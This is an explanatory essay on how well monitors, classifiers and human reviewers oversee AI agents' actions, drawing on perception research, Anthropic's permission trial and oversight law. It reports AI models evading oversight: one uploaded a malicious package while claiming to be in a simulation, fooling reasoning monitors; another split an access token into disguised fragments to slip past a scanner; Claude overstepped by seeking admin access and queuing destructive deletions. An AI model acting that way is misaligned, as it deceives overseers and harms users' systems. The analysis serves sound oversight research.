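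A monitor may even make a mistake because the model it is watching made one. In one of the four incidents Anthropic investigated, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. The company later tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning. These caught the other incidents but would have missed this one because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behaviour reliably.

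A person making the second check can also dismiss real flags. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed monitors' flags on flawed training environments as false alarms, which left the environments in use for longer.

### Checking fewer things

The company could also raise the base rate by checking only actions that can do lasting damage. At the rate Anthropic measured across its customers, about 8,000 of the company's million actions would be irreversible, including all 20 unclear deletions. If the detector still flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would produce 80 false alarms and 18 correct flags. Precision would rise from 0.18% to 18%.

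That is probably too optimistic. A harmless deletion is more likely than a text edit to look like a risky deletion, so many of the original false alarms probably came from irreversible actions. In the worst case, the detector was already flagging all 7,980 harmless irreversible actions, and narrowing the search would remove only a fifth of the false alarms. The company would then do better to drop the detector and have its agents ask before every irreversible action, which would catch all 20.

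Another option is to judge whole sessions. With 50 actions in each, the company would have 20,000 sessions a year, and a 1% false alarm rate would mean only about 200 false alarms. Keeping the rate at 1% would be harder, because a long session has more chances for something to look suspicious. But a monitor that sees the whole session can also notice more. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that split an access token into two disguised fragments to get it past a scanner. The sequence as a whole was clearly unacceptable, even though each step might look acceptable alone.

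### When false alarms are worth it

If there are too many flags to read, the order in which reviewers read them matters. A reviewer who picked 20 of the company's 10,018 flags at random would have less than a 4% chance of seeing even one unclear deletion. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using a detector like theirs to rank runs for human review.

The ranking should account for the size of the possible harm as well as its probability. A one-in-1,000 chance of losing data worth $10 million is an average loss of $10,000, so it should rank above a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000. Ranking doesn't change how many of the flags are real, though, and reviewers would also need to read a random sample from the bottom of the list to see what they were missing.

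Low precision can be acceptable when the harm is large enough. Suppose each check costs $10, so checking every flag costs about $100,000 a year. If agents get 1% of unclear deletions wrong, checking the 18 real flags would prevent about 0.18 wrong deletions a year, or one every five or six years. The checks pay for themselves if the average wrong deletion costs more than about $560,000. For data worth $10 million, they would be well worth the money even though 99.8% of the flags are false.

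Developers can also make each false alarm less disruptive. OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if nothing is wrong. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less often. In a small replay of situations where the model had previously misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and all the ones they missed were low severity.

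The $560,000 figure assumes that whoever checks the flags recognises all 18 real ones, with more than 550 false alarms for each.

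## Do human reviewers catch the rare dangerous case?

A reviewer who reads 10,018 flags to find 18 unclear deletions will probably miss some of the 18, even ones that would be obvious in a shorter list. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

### Looking for something that is hardly ever there

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and two other psychologists gave volunteers a task modelled on airport baggage screening. Each picture showed a jumble of overlapping objects, and the volunteers had to decide whether one of them was a tool. They could look for as long as they liked. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

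Experts also miss more dangerous cases when those cases are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without into the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. Cancer still made up only about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 planted cases in one session, so half the cases showed cancer, and they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in its normal work.

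The radiologists knew during the later session that they were in a study, so the frequency of cancer was not the only difference between the two settings. Evans and colleagues argue that people should try harder when they believe a real patient is involved, which makes motivation an unlikely explanation.

Reviewers can miss more cases because they have become worse at telling dangerous from harmless, or because they demand more evidence before raising an alarm. Researchers separate the two with a pair of formulas:

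sensitivity = z(share of real cases flagged) − z(false alarm rate)

threshold = −½ × [z(share of real cases flagged) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In their normal work, the radiologists flagged 70% of the cancers and 20% of the healthy cases. In the later session, they flagged 88% and 27%. Their sensitivity was therefore 1.37 in normal work and 1.79 in the session, and their threshold was 0.16 and −0.28, respectively. When cancer was rare, they needed more evidence to flag a case and were worse at telling cancers from healthy cases.

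*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people set a much higher threshold of evidence but had no reliable effect on their sensitivity, and professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in threshold, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished and that the true effect is somewhat smaller.

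Demanding more evidence of something rare is often sensible, but the right threshold also depends on how harmful a miss would be, and people don't adjust enough for that. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards helped people find rare targets, but frequency had the stronger effect when the two conflicted.

Surprisingly, Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. Nearly all the feedback confirms there was nothing to find, so people probably learn to expect nothing. A reviewer who gets prompt, accurate feedback on thousands of harmless actions might therefore become less likely to stop a dangerous one.

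The effect can be much worse for extremely rare targets. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Unclear deletions would make up 0.18% of the hypothetical company's flags. If its reviewers did as badly as the players did with the rarest items, they would find about five of the 18 unclear deletions. These figures are only a rough guide, because reading commands is a different task from searching pictures.

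### Tiredness and trust

Rarity makes people miss things, and so does fading attention over a long watch. But classic experiments on fading attention used brief signals, which people could miss by losing concentration for a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a mammogram, by contrast, stays on the screen until the reader moves on.

People can also trust a machine too much because it is usually right, a tendency called automation bias. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots overlooked problems that an automated system had missed, or followed its mistaken prompts. The pilots made these errors about 55% of the time, even though they had the information to catch the system's mistakes. Wolfe's volunteers had no machine to trust, so automation bias can't explain why they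 missed tools.

It is harder to separate the effect of rarity from that of wandering attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. The rare targets appeared in 10% of displays, so the result may not hold for much rarer ones, but if it does, rarity may cause misses largely because people get bored and their minds wander.

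Someone who approves an agent's commands faces all of these problems. Dangerous commands are rare, sessions are long, and the agent is usually right.

### A dangerous command in every session

In August 2026, Anthropic published a trial that tested people on such commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, but the research company recorded the answer.

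The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's permission classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed only six that a tester had blocked.

A human check would also have added little to the classifier. The testers caught six of the 116 commands it let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

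Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more earlier requests. Growing habit or tiredness could explain much of that drop, although testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to approve from the start. Neither explanation accounts for the 83% of dangerous commands that testers missed early on.

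The testers' own projects were not at risk, so they may reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. A developer with a live customer database might be more careful. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This suggests that the problem isn't limited to paid testers, but users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

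The trial also used commands that were clearly dangerous. In Ji and colleagues' tests with ambiguous requests, auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorised actions, so its 89% success in the trial is weak evidence of how it would handle unclear deletions. People might do better on unclear deletions than they did in the trial, because engineers know what their own requests meant, or worse, because an unclear deletion looks less alarming.

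Finally, Anthropic was testing its own product. Its account leaves out how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked, and a reviewer who blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests make people careless, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims and points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. Still, the gap between the testers and the classifier is so large that these objections probably wouldn't reverse the result for obviously dangerous commands.

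Careless approvals can also do harm later if a developer uses them as training data. The testers approved 910 dangerous commands, and in training, each such approval would label the command as acceptable. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this could create a feedback loop, in which tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed proposals and training then teaches the model to produce more of them.

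### Rejecting plans but approving commands

Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic, but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

The 3% doesn't by itself show carelessness. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejected exactly the dangerous ones would approve 99.9% of all commands. The trial is much better evidence because it shows what people did when they should have said no. The 39% doesn't show that people judge plans accurately either. Someone may reject a safe plan because they prefer another way of doing the job.

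But the difference does suggest where people think carefully about a decision. A plan is about what the user wants, which the user knows better than anyone else. A permission request often interrupts other work with a technical question about one command. An engineer who reads "delete all customer records from before 2020" in a plan can easily say that the company still needs them, but may not notice that the eventual command names the wrong table.

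*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later command. People therefore seem better suited to approving the purpose of a deletion, while a classifier or another automated check compares each command with what they approved.

People also miss mistakes when they review finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent on short programming tasks. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake but passed the automatic checks. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases where they failed to do so, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

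Participants spent almost twice as long on tasks where they caught the mistake (10.8 minutes) as on tasks where they missed it (5.8 minutes). The mistakes were not rare, so rarity alone can't explain why participants missed them. However, the tasks were artificial, which *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* says is true of most controlled studies of oversight. People may also know their own code better than the code in the study.

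### How experts learn to recognise danger

Companies could give the rare cases to experienced staff instead. Whether that helps depends on how they got their experience.

Kahneman had long studied errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and other experts who make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, they agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which something in the situation brings back what a person has learned from earlier ones. People can develop this skill only if the environment contains regular patterns that reliably indicate what is happening, and if they have had enough practice and good feedback to learn those patterns.

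Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they couldn't explain how. The signs were real, and the nurses had seen enough sick babies to learn them. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because any reliable public sign that a share will rise should already have raised its price. Firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding don't meet the second. There may still be signs that the building is about to collapse, but the firefighters have had no chance to learn them.

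Unclear deletions probably meet the first condition at least partly, since a table that someone opened yesterday is more likely to matter than one nobody has touched for years. But they don't meet the second. If the company has 50 engineers who share the 20 unclear deletions equally, each engineer sees one every two and a half years and learns the right answer to one every five years. So a senior engineer with excellent intuitions about code may have none worth trusting about these deletions. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven pattern "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule among professionals.

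The engineer may not notice the difference, because a wrong intuition can feel like a right one. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise judging an intuition by the environment and the person's history of learning in it, rather than by the person's confidence. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were overconfident, which supports this advice.

Reviewers can even learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein describe a doctor in the early twentieth century who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues but didn't wash his hands, so he infected them and his predictions came true. A reviewer who always refuses one team's deletion requests could become convinced that the team is careless, because they would never see one of its deletions turn out well.

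Human experts therefore face much the same shortage of feedback as the agent, but they can still reason about a case they don't recognise. Petrov had never seen a real attack on his screens, but he could ask why one would begin with only five missiles. Such reasoning takes time and attention, which people who approve hundreds of commands a day rarely give to each one.

### Planting known cases

Many countries require airport security to use a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a fake image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener spots it, the system immediately shows that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly scores fall too low must take extra training.

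Planted cases can also help people find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding 50 planted targets to every 250 ordinary displays helped the students find more of the real targets without causing more false alarms.

However, when students looked for both Ts and Os but all the planted targets were Ts, they became no better at finding Os. Eye tracking in another experiment suggested that planted targets mainly drew people's eyes to similar-looking shapes. If the same is true of reviewing commands, planting commands that delete customer tables might not help a reviewer notice one that leaks a password.

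Chen and Howe (2016) got less encouraging results in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. They used volunteers and artificial images to compare two methods that took the same amount of effort. Either two people examined every image, or one person examined every image along with many planted targets. In a test with tumour-like shapes, the planted targets helped people find more real targets but also caused more false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity. Chen and Howe decided not to recommend a trial in clinics.

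Other remedies have worked less well. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to improve the detection of rare targets, including making people work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only one that helped was giving people bursts of searches in which targets were common and they received feedback, but this also caused more false alarms. Chen and Howe note that the effect wears off within a few dozen images.

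More false alarms may be worth accepting in exchange for fewer wrong deletions, and planting cases would be cheap. If the company added about 1,100 planted deletions to its 10,018 flags, deletions that deserve attention would make up 10% of the list instead of 0.18%. At $10 a check, this would cost another $11,000 a year.

Planted cases would measure reviewers' performance even if they didn't improve it. Suppose reviewers miss 30 of 100 planted deletions. The 95% confidence interval for their miss rate on such cases would be about 21% to 40%. The company could never get an estimate that precise from ten real verdicts a year. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed cases could prompt a break, a change of task or retraining. Evans and colleagues showed that cases can be planted unobtrusively, since no radiologist reported recognising one during normal work. But a planted case needs a known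 answer, so the method works better for clearly wrong deletions than for ones where experts would disagree.

### Asking less often

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that people can't approve every action as agents take on longer tasks, and recommends reviewing some actions in batches. If the company's agents asked only about irreversible actions, unclear deletions would be about as common among the requests as cancer is in screening mammograms. If reviewers saw those 8,000 actions in batches of 20, they would review 400 batches a year, and up to one batch in 20 would contain an unclear deletion.

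Each reviewer would then have more time per decision and more reason to expect a problem. But the deletion would be one line among 20, and a reviewer might approve the batch because the other 19 looked fine. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with larger decisions, but Dissanayake and colleagues' results show that people can still miss a mistake inside one. Batches should probably contain related actions and list the irreversible ones first.

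People also have to review an irreversible action before it happens. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls review afterwards "notification rather than control". Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, despite the results of its trial. That advice is reasonable if they make a few such decisions carefully, but not if they have already reviewed dozens of requests that afternoon.

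### Rehearsal and loss of skill

Simulators can provide some of the practice that real work doesn't. The fire commanders Klein studied drew on more than a decade of experience, both real and "virtual", which included imagining and discussing fires. Engineers could practise on hundreds of staged deletions and learn the right answer to each.

The programming study offers indirect evidence. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden mistakes in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had turned out. They had also practiced the tasks more by then, so feedback may not explain all of the improvement.

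Rehearsal may improve judgement without keeping people alert. In the same study, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the agent had visibly failed in the task just before. When one correct task came in between, they caught only one of 11. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the alertness a failure produces can fade almost immediately. Simulator scores may also overstate how well people do in normal work, because people expect trouble in a simulator. The radiologists missed 12% of cancers in a session where half the cases showed cancer, but 30% in normal work.

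People can also lose skill once an agent takes over their work. Mitchell and colleagues trace this concern to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator still has to take over when something unusual happens. Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies including regular work without AI, rotation between tasks and enforced breaks. The World Economic Forum also argues for regular unaided work, comparing it with the requirement that pilots sometimes fly without the autopilot. These proposals draw on research into older kinds of automation, and there is much less evidence about how well they work for people overseeing AI agents.

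The limited evidence suggests that reviewers catch more mistakes when they are skilled in the underlying work. Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the overall trend was statistically significant. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Engineers who stop managing databases themselves may therefore become worse at spotting a bad deletion, even if they approve many of the agent's commands.

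## Should such decisions stay with humans by default?

Neither the hypothetical company's agents nor its engineers have much of a track record on unclear deletions, but somebody has to decide on them. Many people would say a human should decide unless good evidence supports handing the decision to an agent. Companies can keep a human in charge in several ways, though, and some leave the human very little to do.

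### Five kinds of human authority

Suppose an engineer wants to "get rid of the old data". They could find and delete the tables themselves, or ask an agent which tables to delete and then decide. The company could instead let the agent prepare the deletion but require someone's approval before it runs. It could also let the agent announce the deletion and proceed unless somebody vetoes it within an hour. Or it could set limits in advance, such as a ban on deleting customer tables, and leave everything else to the agent.

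| The person... | If nobody responds | What the person has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| decides alone | no deletion | everything that matters to the choice |
| decides with AI advice | no deletion | whether the advice is wrong |
| must approve | no deletion | whether this deletion is wrong |
| may veto | deletion goes ahead | that this deletion is wrong, within the hour |
| sets limits in advance | deletion goes ahead unless a limit forbids it | which kinds of deletion are dangerous, before one comes up |

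An approval rule protects the company when a reviewer is on holiday, but not when a reviewer clicks "yes" without reading the request. Langer and colleagues add two more forms of human involvement, a stop button and a review after someone contests a decision. A stop button could interrupt a long series of deletions but not a deletion that takes a second, and a review after a complaint comes too late to prevent data loss.

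A company that requires approval for every action may still drift into using limits set in advance, written by individual engineers who want fewer interruptions. Anthropic found that by June 2026 almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypassed permission prompts.

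### Comparing a known error rate with an uncertain one

Suppose the company's engineers get 5% of unclear deletions wrong, and an agent has made 40 such decisions without an error. Two reasonable ways to estimate the agent's error rate lead to different choices about whether the engineers or the agent should make these decisions.

One is to start with a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before any decisions come in. After s errors in n decisions, the expected error rate is

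(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no errors in 40 decisions, the rule of succession estimates the agent's error rate at 1/42, or 2.4%, which favours the agent. Using the exact 95% upper bound instead gives 7.2%, which favours the engineers.

If every mistake costs the same and the company cares only about its average loss, it should use the 2.4% estimate of the agent's error rate. But the true rate could be much higher, which is a reason for caution. The table applies the uniform prior to the next 100 deletions and treats the engineers' 5% error rate as exactly known.

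| Over the next 100 deletions | Engineers | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected mistakes | 5 | 2.4 |
| Chance of ten or more mistakes | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Chance of 15 or more mistakes | 0.01% | 0.4% |

The agent would probably make fewer mistakes than the engineers, but it is about 30 times as likely to make 15 or more. That risk gives a company a reason to prefer the engineers if 15 wrong deletions would ruin it and ten wouldn't, but not if it simply loses a fixed amount with each mistake.

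The engineers' 5% may be uncertain too. If it comes from two errors in 40 decisions, the same cautious method gives them an upper bound of 15%, and the uniform prior gives an expected rate of 7.1%. Both methods would then favour the agent. People who use the cautious figure for the AI and the average for humans assume that the human record is much better established, which is usually not true for rare decisions.

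Both methods also count every mistake as equally bad. If the agent's mistakes do more than about 2.1 times as much harm on average as the engineers', the engineers would be the better choice, even with an error rate of 5% against the agent's 2.4%. For example, an engineer might delete one table too many, while an agent that misunderstood the same request might delete the whole database.

The company could also postpone the choice and have the engineers keep making the deletions while the agent records what it would have done. After 19 more clean verdicts, 59 in all, the upper bound on the agent's error rate would fall just below 5%. That would take about two years at ten verdicts a year, and under the uniform prior the agent has a 68% chance of getting through them without an error. The engineers would make 40 unclear deletions in that time and get about two wrong, while the agent would be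 expected to get about one wrong. Waiting would therefore lead to about one extra mistake, which seems acceptable if handing over would be hard to reverse.

How humans take part in the decision matters as much as the choice between human and machine. Keeping the decision with humans could mean that engineers approve each deletion the agent proposes, or that they decide alone. If they approved proposals and caught mistakes no more often than the testers in Anthropic's trial did, the expected error rate would fall only from 2.4% to 2.1%. If they decided alone, it would be 5%.

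### The case for a human default

One argument for leaving such decisions to humans by default is accountability. An engineer who deletes the wrong records can explain the decision, apologise, lose a job or face a lawsuit. No one can hold a model accountable in a way that would satisfy a customer. However, a court can hold a company liable for what its agents do, even if no engineer approved each action. Accountability therefore requires some person or organisation to answer for the outcome, but does not necessarily require a person to make every choice.

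The argument for leaving decisions to humans is stronger when people disagree about values. A manager with the right authority could settle the dispute between the privacy lawyer and the analyst over former customers' records, even if others thought the manager was wrong. The agent would not have that authority, however accurate it was. But one policy can settle hundreds of future cases, so the argument supports having humans set the rules more than having them approve each deletion.

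Another argument is that the burden of proof should fall on the new system. A new drug has to pass trials before doctors may prescribe it, even if the treatment it replaces has never had a proper trial. Similarly, people could keep making these decisions until tests show that the AI system works. People also know something about how human experts fail, whereas a new model may have a flaw nobody has thought of.

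The reply is that a requirement for human approval is itself a safety measure and should also need evidence that it works. Manheim and Homewood say that human oversight can work only if designers build the system for it and can give a substantive argument that the oversight does what they intend. Otherwise, the person may provide only a "veneer of human oversight" over an automated process. The company could cheaply gather some of this evidence by planting cases with known answers among its reviewers' ordinary work.

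Copies of one model may also repeat the same mistake everywhere. Suppose a software update gives a customer table a misleading name at 1,000 companies, and each company must decide whether to delete it. If each company's engineer has an independent 5% chance of deleting it wrongly, about 50 companies will lose data, and almost certainly fewer than 100. If all 1,000 use identical agents, the expected number might be only 24, but with a 97.6% chance that no company loses data and a 2.4% chance that all of them do.

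This matters most when the harm grows faster than the number of mistakes. A bank that loses its records can reconstruct some of them from other banks, but not if all the banks lost theirs on the same day. If the losses only add up, the lower average still favours the agents. Engineers also make the same mistakes as each other, because they read the same manuals and would see the same misleading name. A developer can correct every copy of a model at once, while retraining 1,000 engineers takes much longer. For irreversible deletions, though, the correction helps only the companies whose agents haven't acted yet. Using different models at different companies would reduce the risk if the models didn't share the flaw.

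A company may also find it difficult to take a decision back from an AI, whereas if it keeps the decision with people, it can still hand it over next year. Engineers who stop making these deletions lose practice, so after five years the company may be unable to return to the old arrangement.

### Blame without control

One argument against leaving these decisions to humans by default is that people often make them badly. They miss rare dangers, tire over long sessions and approve what a usually reliable machine proposes. One could reply that these failures come from approving proposals rather than making decisions, and that someone who made a few decisions carefully would do better. This is plausible, but it supports a human default only for a small number of decisions, and gives little support to a rule that someone must click "approve" hundreds of times a day.

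Sometimes a decision happens too fast for a person to supervise. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an engine's fuel injectors, for which engineers set limits beforehand. Engineers can do this because they understand the whole device and can describe the situations it will meet, whereas a general-purpose agent meets situations that nobody has described. Manheim and Homewood also cite Mitchell and others, who argued in 2025 that people should therefore never build fully autonomous general systems. If neither live review nor advance limits would work for a decision, a company can still refuse to involve an agent in it.

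*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the technology and society researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, raises a different worry, that human operators take the blame when an automated system fails, even if they had little control over what happened. Elish compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One of her cases is the Air France airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing information. They made errors and stalled the aircraft, but the system had given them little practice at handling such a situation.

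Something similar could happen to an engineer who approves an agent's request to delete data late in the afternoon. The log would include the engineer's name and the time of the click, but it might not show that the engineer had answered 60 other requests that day or that the prompt didn't mention customer records.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for such oversight and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. The policies may also do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm and to blame frontline staff when it fails. Green proposes that agencies first justify using the algorithm at all, then show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

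A defender of the default can accept most of this. Langer and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective only if they have enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, and intentions that fit the role. In their view, meeting these conditions amounts to being morally responsible for the outcome and having the right intentions. An engineer who sees what a deletion would remove, has time to check it and can refuse without penalty meets the conditions. The tired engineer with 60 requests doesn't, so it would be unfair to blame them and unwise to rely on them.

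Elish's and Green's arguments therefore count more against nominal human control than against human decisions, and they don't show that an AI would decide better. They do imply that the company can't make an untrustworthy agent acceptable just by adding an approval button.

### What current rules require

Most current rules protect people's ability to intervene and stop well short of requiring a person to make each decision. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the human oversight rule of the EU's AI Act as amended in July 2026. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these so that people can effectively oversee them in use, which includes:

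- understanding what the system can and can't do, and monitoring it for anomalies
- staying aware of automation bias
- deciding not to use the system, or overriding or reversing its output
- interrupting it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. But the article sets no share of mistakes that overseers must catch, and Manheim and Homewood object that the Act provides no evidence for its claim that oversight is effective. Telling people to remain aware of automation bias is also a rather weak remedy. Langer and colleagues' seminar did not resolve how to apply the rule to more autonomous agents.

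The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each wrongly confirms 5% of false matches, and they err independently, only 0.25% of false matches will get past both. If half of each person's errors come from faces that would fool anyone, about 2.6% will. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the check is disproportionate under EU or national law, and a false match can do great harm in those settings.

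None of these oversight duties applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers originally set the dates as August 2026 and August 2027. Even once the duties apply, an agent that tidies up a software company's databases probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

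Governments have made firmer promises about nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement is a treaty. The review's commitment is broader because it also covers actions that inform the decision, such as judging a warning, which was Petrov's job. A promise that covers only the final decision would allow an AI to do that job, so a leader could keep full authority while relying on a warning that no person had assessed.

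In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its AI models, with the overriding aim that humans keep meaningful control over AI. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. According to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026), Microsoft isn't yet training models on the draft and plans to use a revised version from 2027. If the training works, people will be able to stop a model, but they will still have to notice when they should.

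OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, gives models more room to judge. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, explains that models should use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. An agent told to "get rid of the old data" could therefore reasonably work out which tables the engineer meant, but should be much more careful about deleting them permanently.

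The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's new Model Spec is similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), is that many of the added examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. That would be a serious gap for ambiguous decisions, where two of the Spec's values may support opposite answers.

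In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a classifier makes most of the decisions, but Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The classifier should never approve actions classed as "hard denies", such as sending secrets outside the organisation. To carry out one of these, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves, which is harder to do by reflex than clicking "yes". This safeguard can still fail if the classifier doesn't recognise an action as a hard deny.

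### When should an agent ask?

Most proposals for passing a decision from an agent to a person, known as escalation, depend on how irreversible the action is, how much is at stake and how uncertain the agent is. A simple cost comparison shows how these fit together. Let p be the chance that the agent is wrong, L the loss if it is, r the share of such mistakes that a person would catch, and c the cost of asking. The agent should ask when

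p × r × L > c

Irreversibility enters through L, because a deletion that a backup can undo costs only the time needed to restore the data.

If asking a person costs $10 and people catch half the mistakes, an agent about to delete data worth $1,000 should ask when it has more than a 2% chance of being wrong. For data worth $10 million, it should ask when that chance is above one in 500,000. Hardly any agent could show that its chance of error was that low, so a company might as well require it to ask every time. The agent's estimate of its uncertainty matters mainly when the stakes are moderate.

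The formula also shows why asking more often can backfire. If reviewers get tired and r falls from 50% to 5%, each question is worth a tenth as much. Suppose 400 of the company's 8,000 irreversible actions a year affect customer data. Reviewing each of those 400 for ten minutes would take about 67 hours, which one engineer could manage. Reviewing all 8,000 at the same pace would take more than 1,300 hours, so people would probably start clicking through them without much thought.

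The main difficulty is recognising the critical case, which somebody has to do before any of this can work. An agent that mistakes a table of customer records for scratch data might put its value at $100 and the chance of a mistake at 1%. The expected loss is then $1, so the agent won't ask. Lowering the threshold for asking would help only if the agent then asked about scratch tables too. The same problem applies to the theorems on asking for help.

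An agent is also likely to get wrong the cases it fails to recognise as unclear. Suppose it faces 20 unclear deletions a year. It refers 18 to engineers, who get 5% of them wrong, but doesn't recognise that the other two are unclear and gets half of them wrong. The engineers would make 0.9 mistakes a year on average and the agent one, so a tenth of the deletions would cause more than half of the mistakes.

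Escalation rules should therefore rely on facts a program can check wherever possible, and less on the agent's impression. Anthropic has partly adopted this approach. Its classifier now receives information about unsaved code changes before a command that could discard them. Before an agent sends code to another location, the system checks whether the destination is public or private, because the same command can be routine for a private destination and a leak for a public one. Before a deletion, a program could check for customer records, recent use and backups.

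Anthropic also reports cases where its classifier recognised a dangerous action. In one long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. In another case, someone asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. These cases show that an automated check can catch serious mistakes, but not how many it missed.

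Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This is a sensible response to an agent that keeps trying things it shouldn't do, but it wouldn't help with a single wrong deletion that the classifier allowed, because there would be no block to count.

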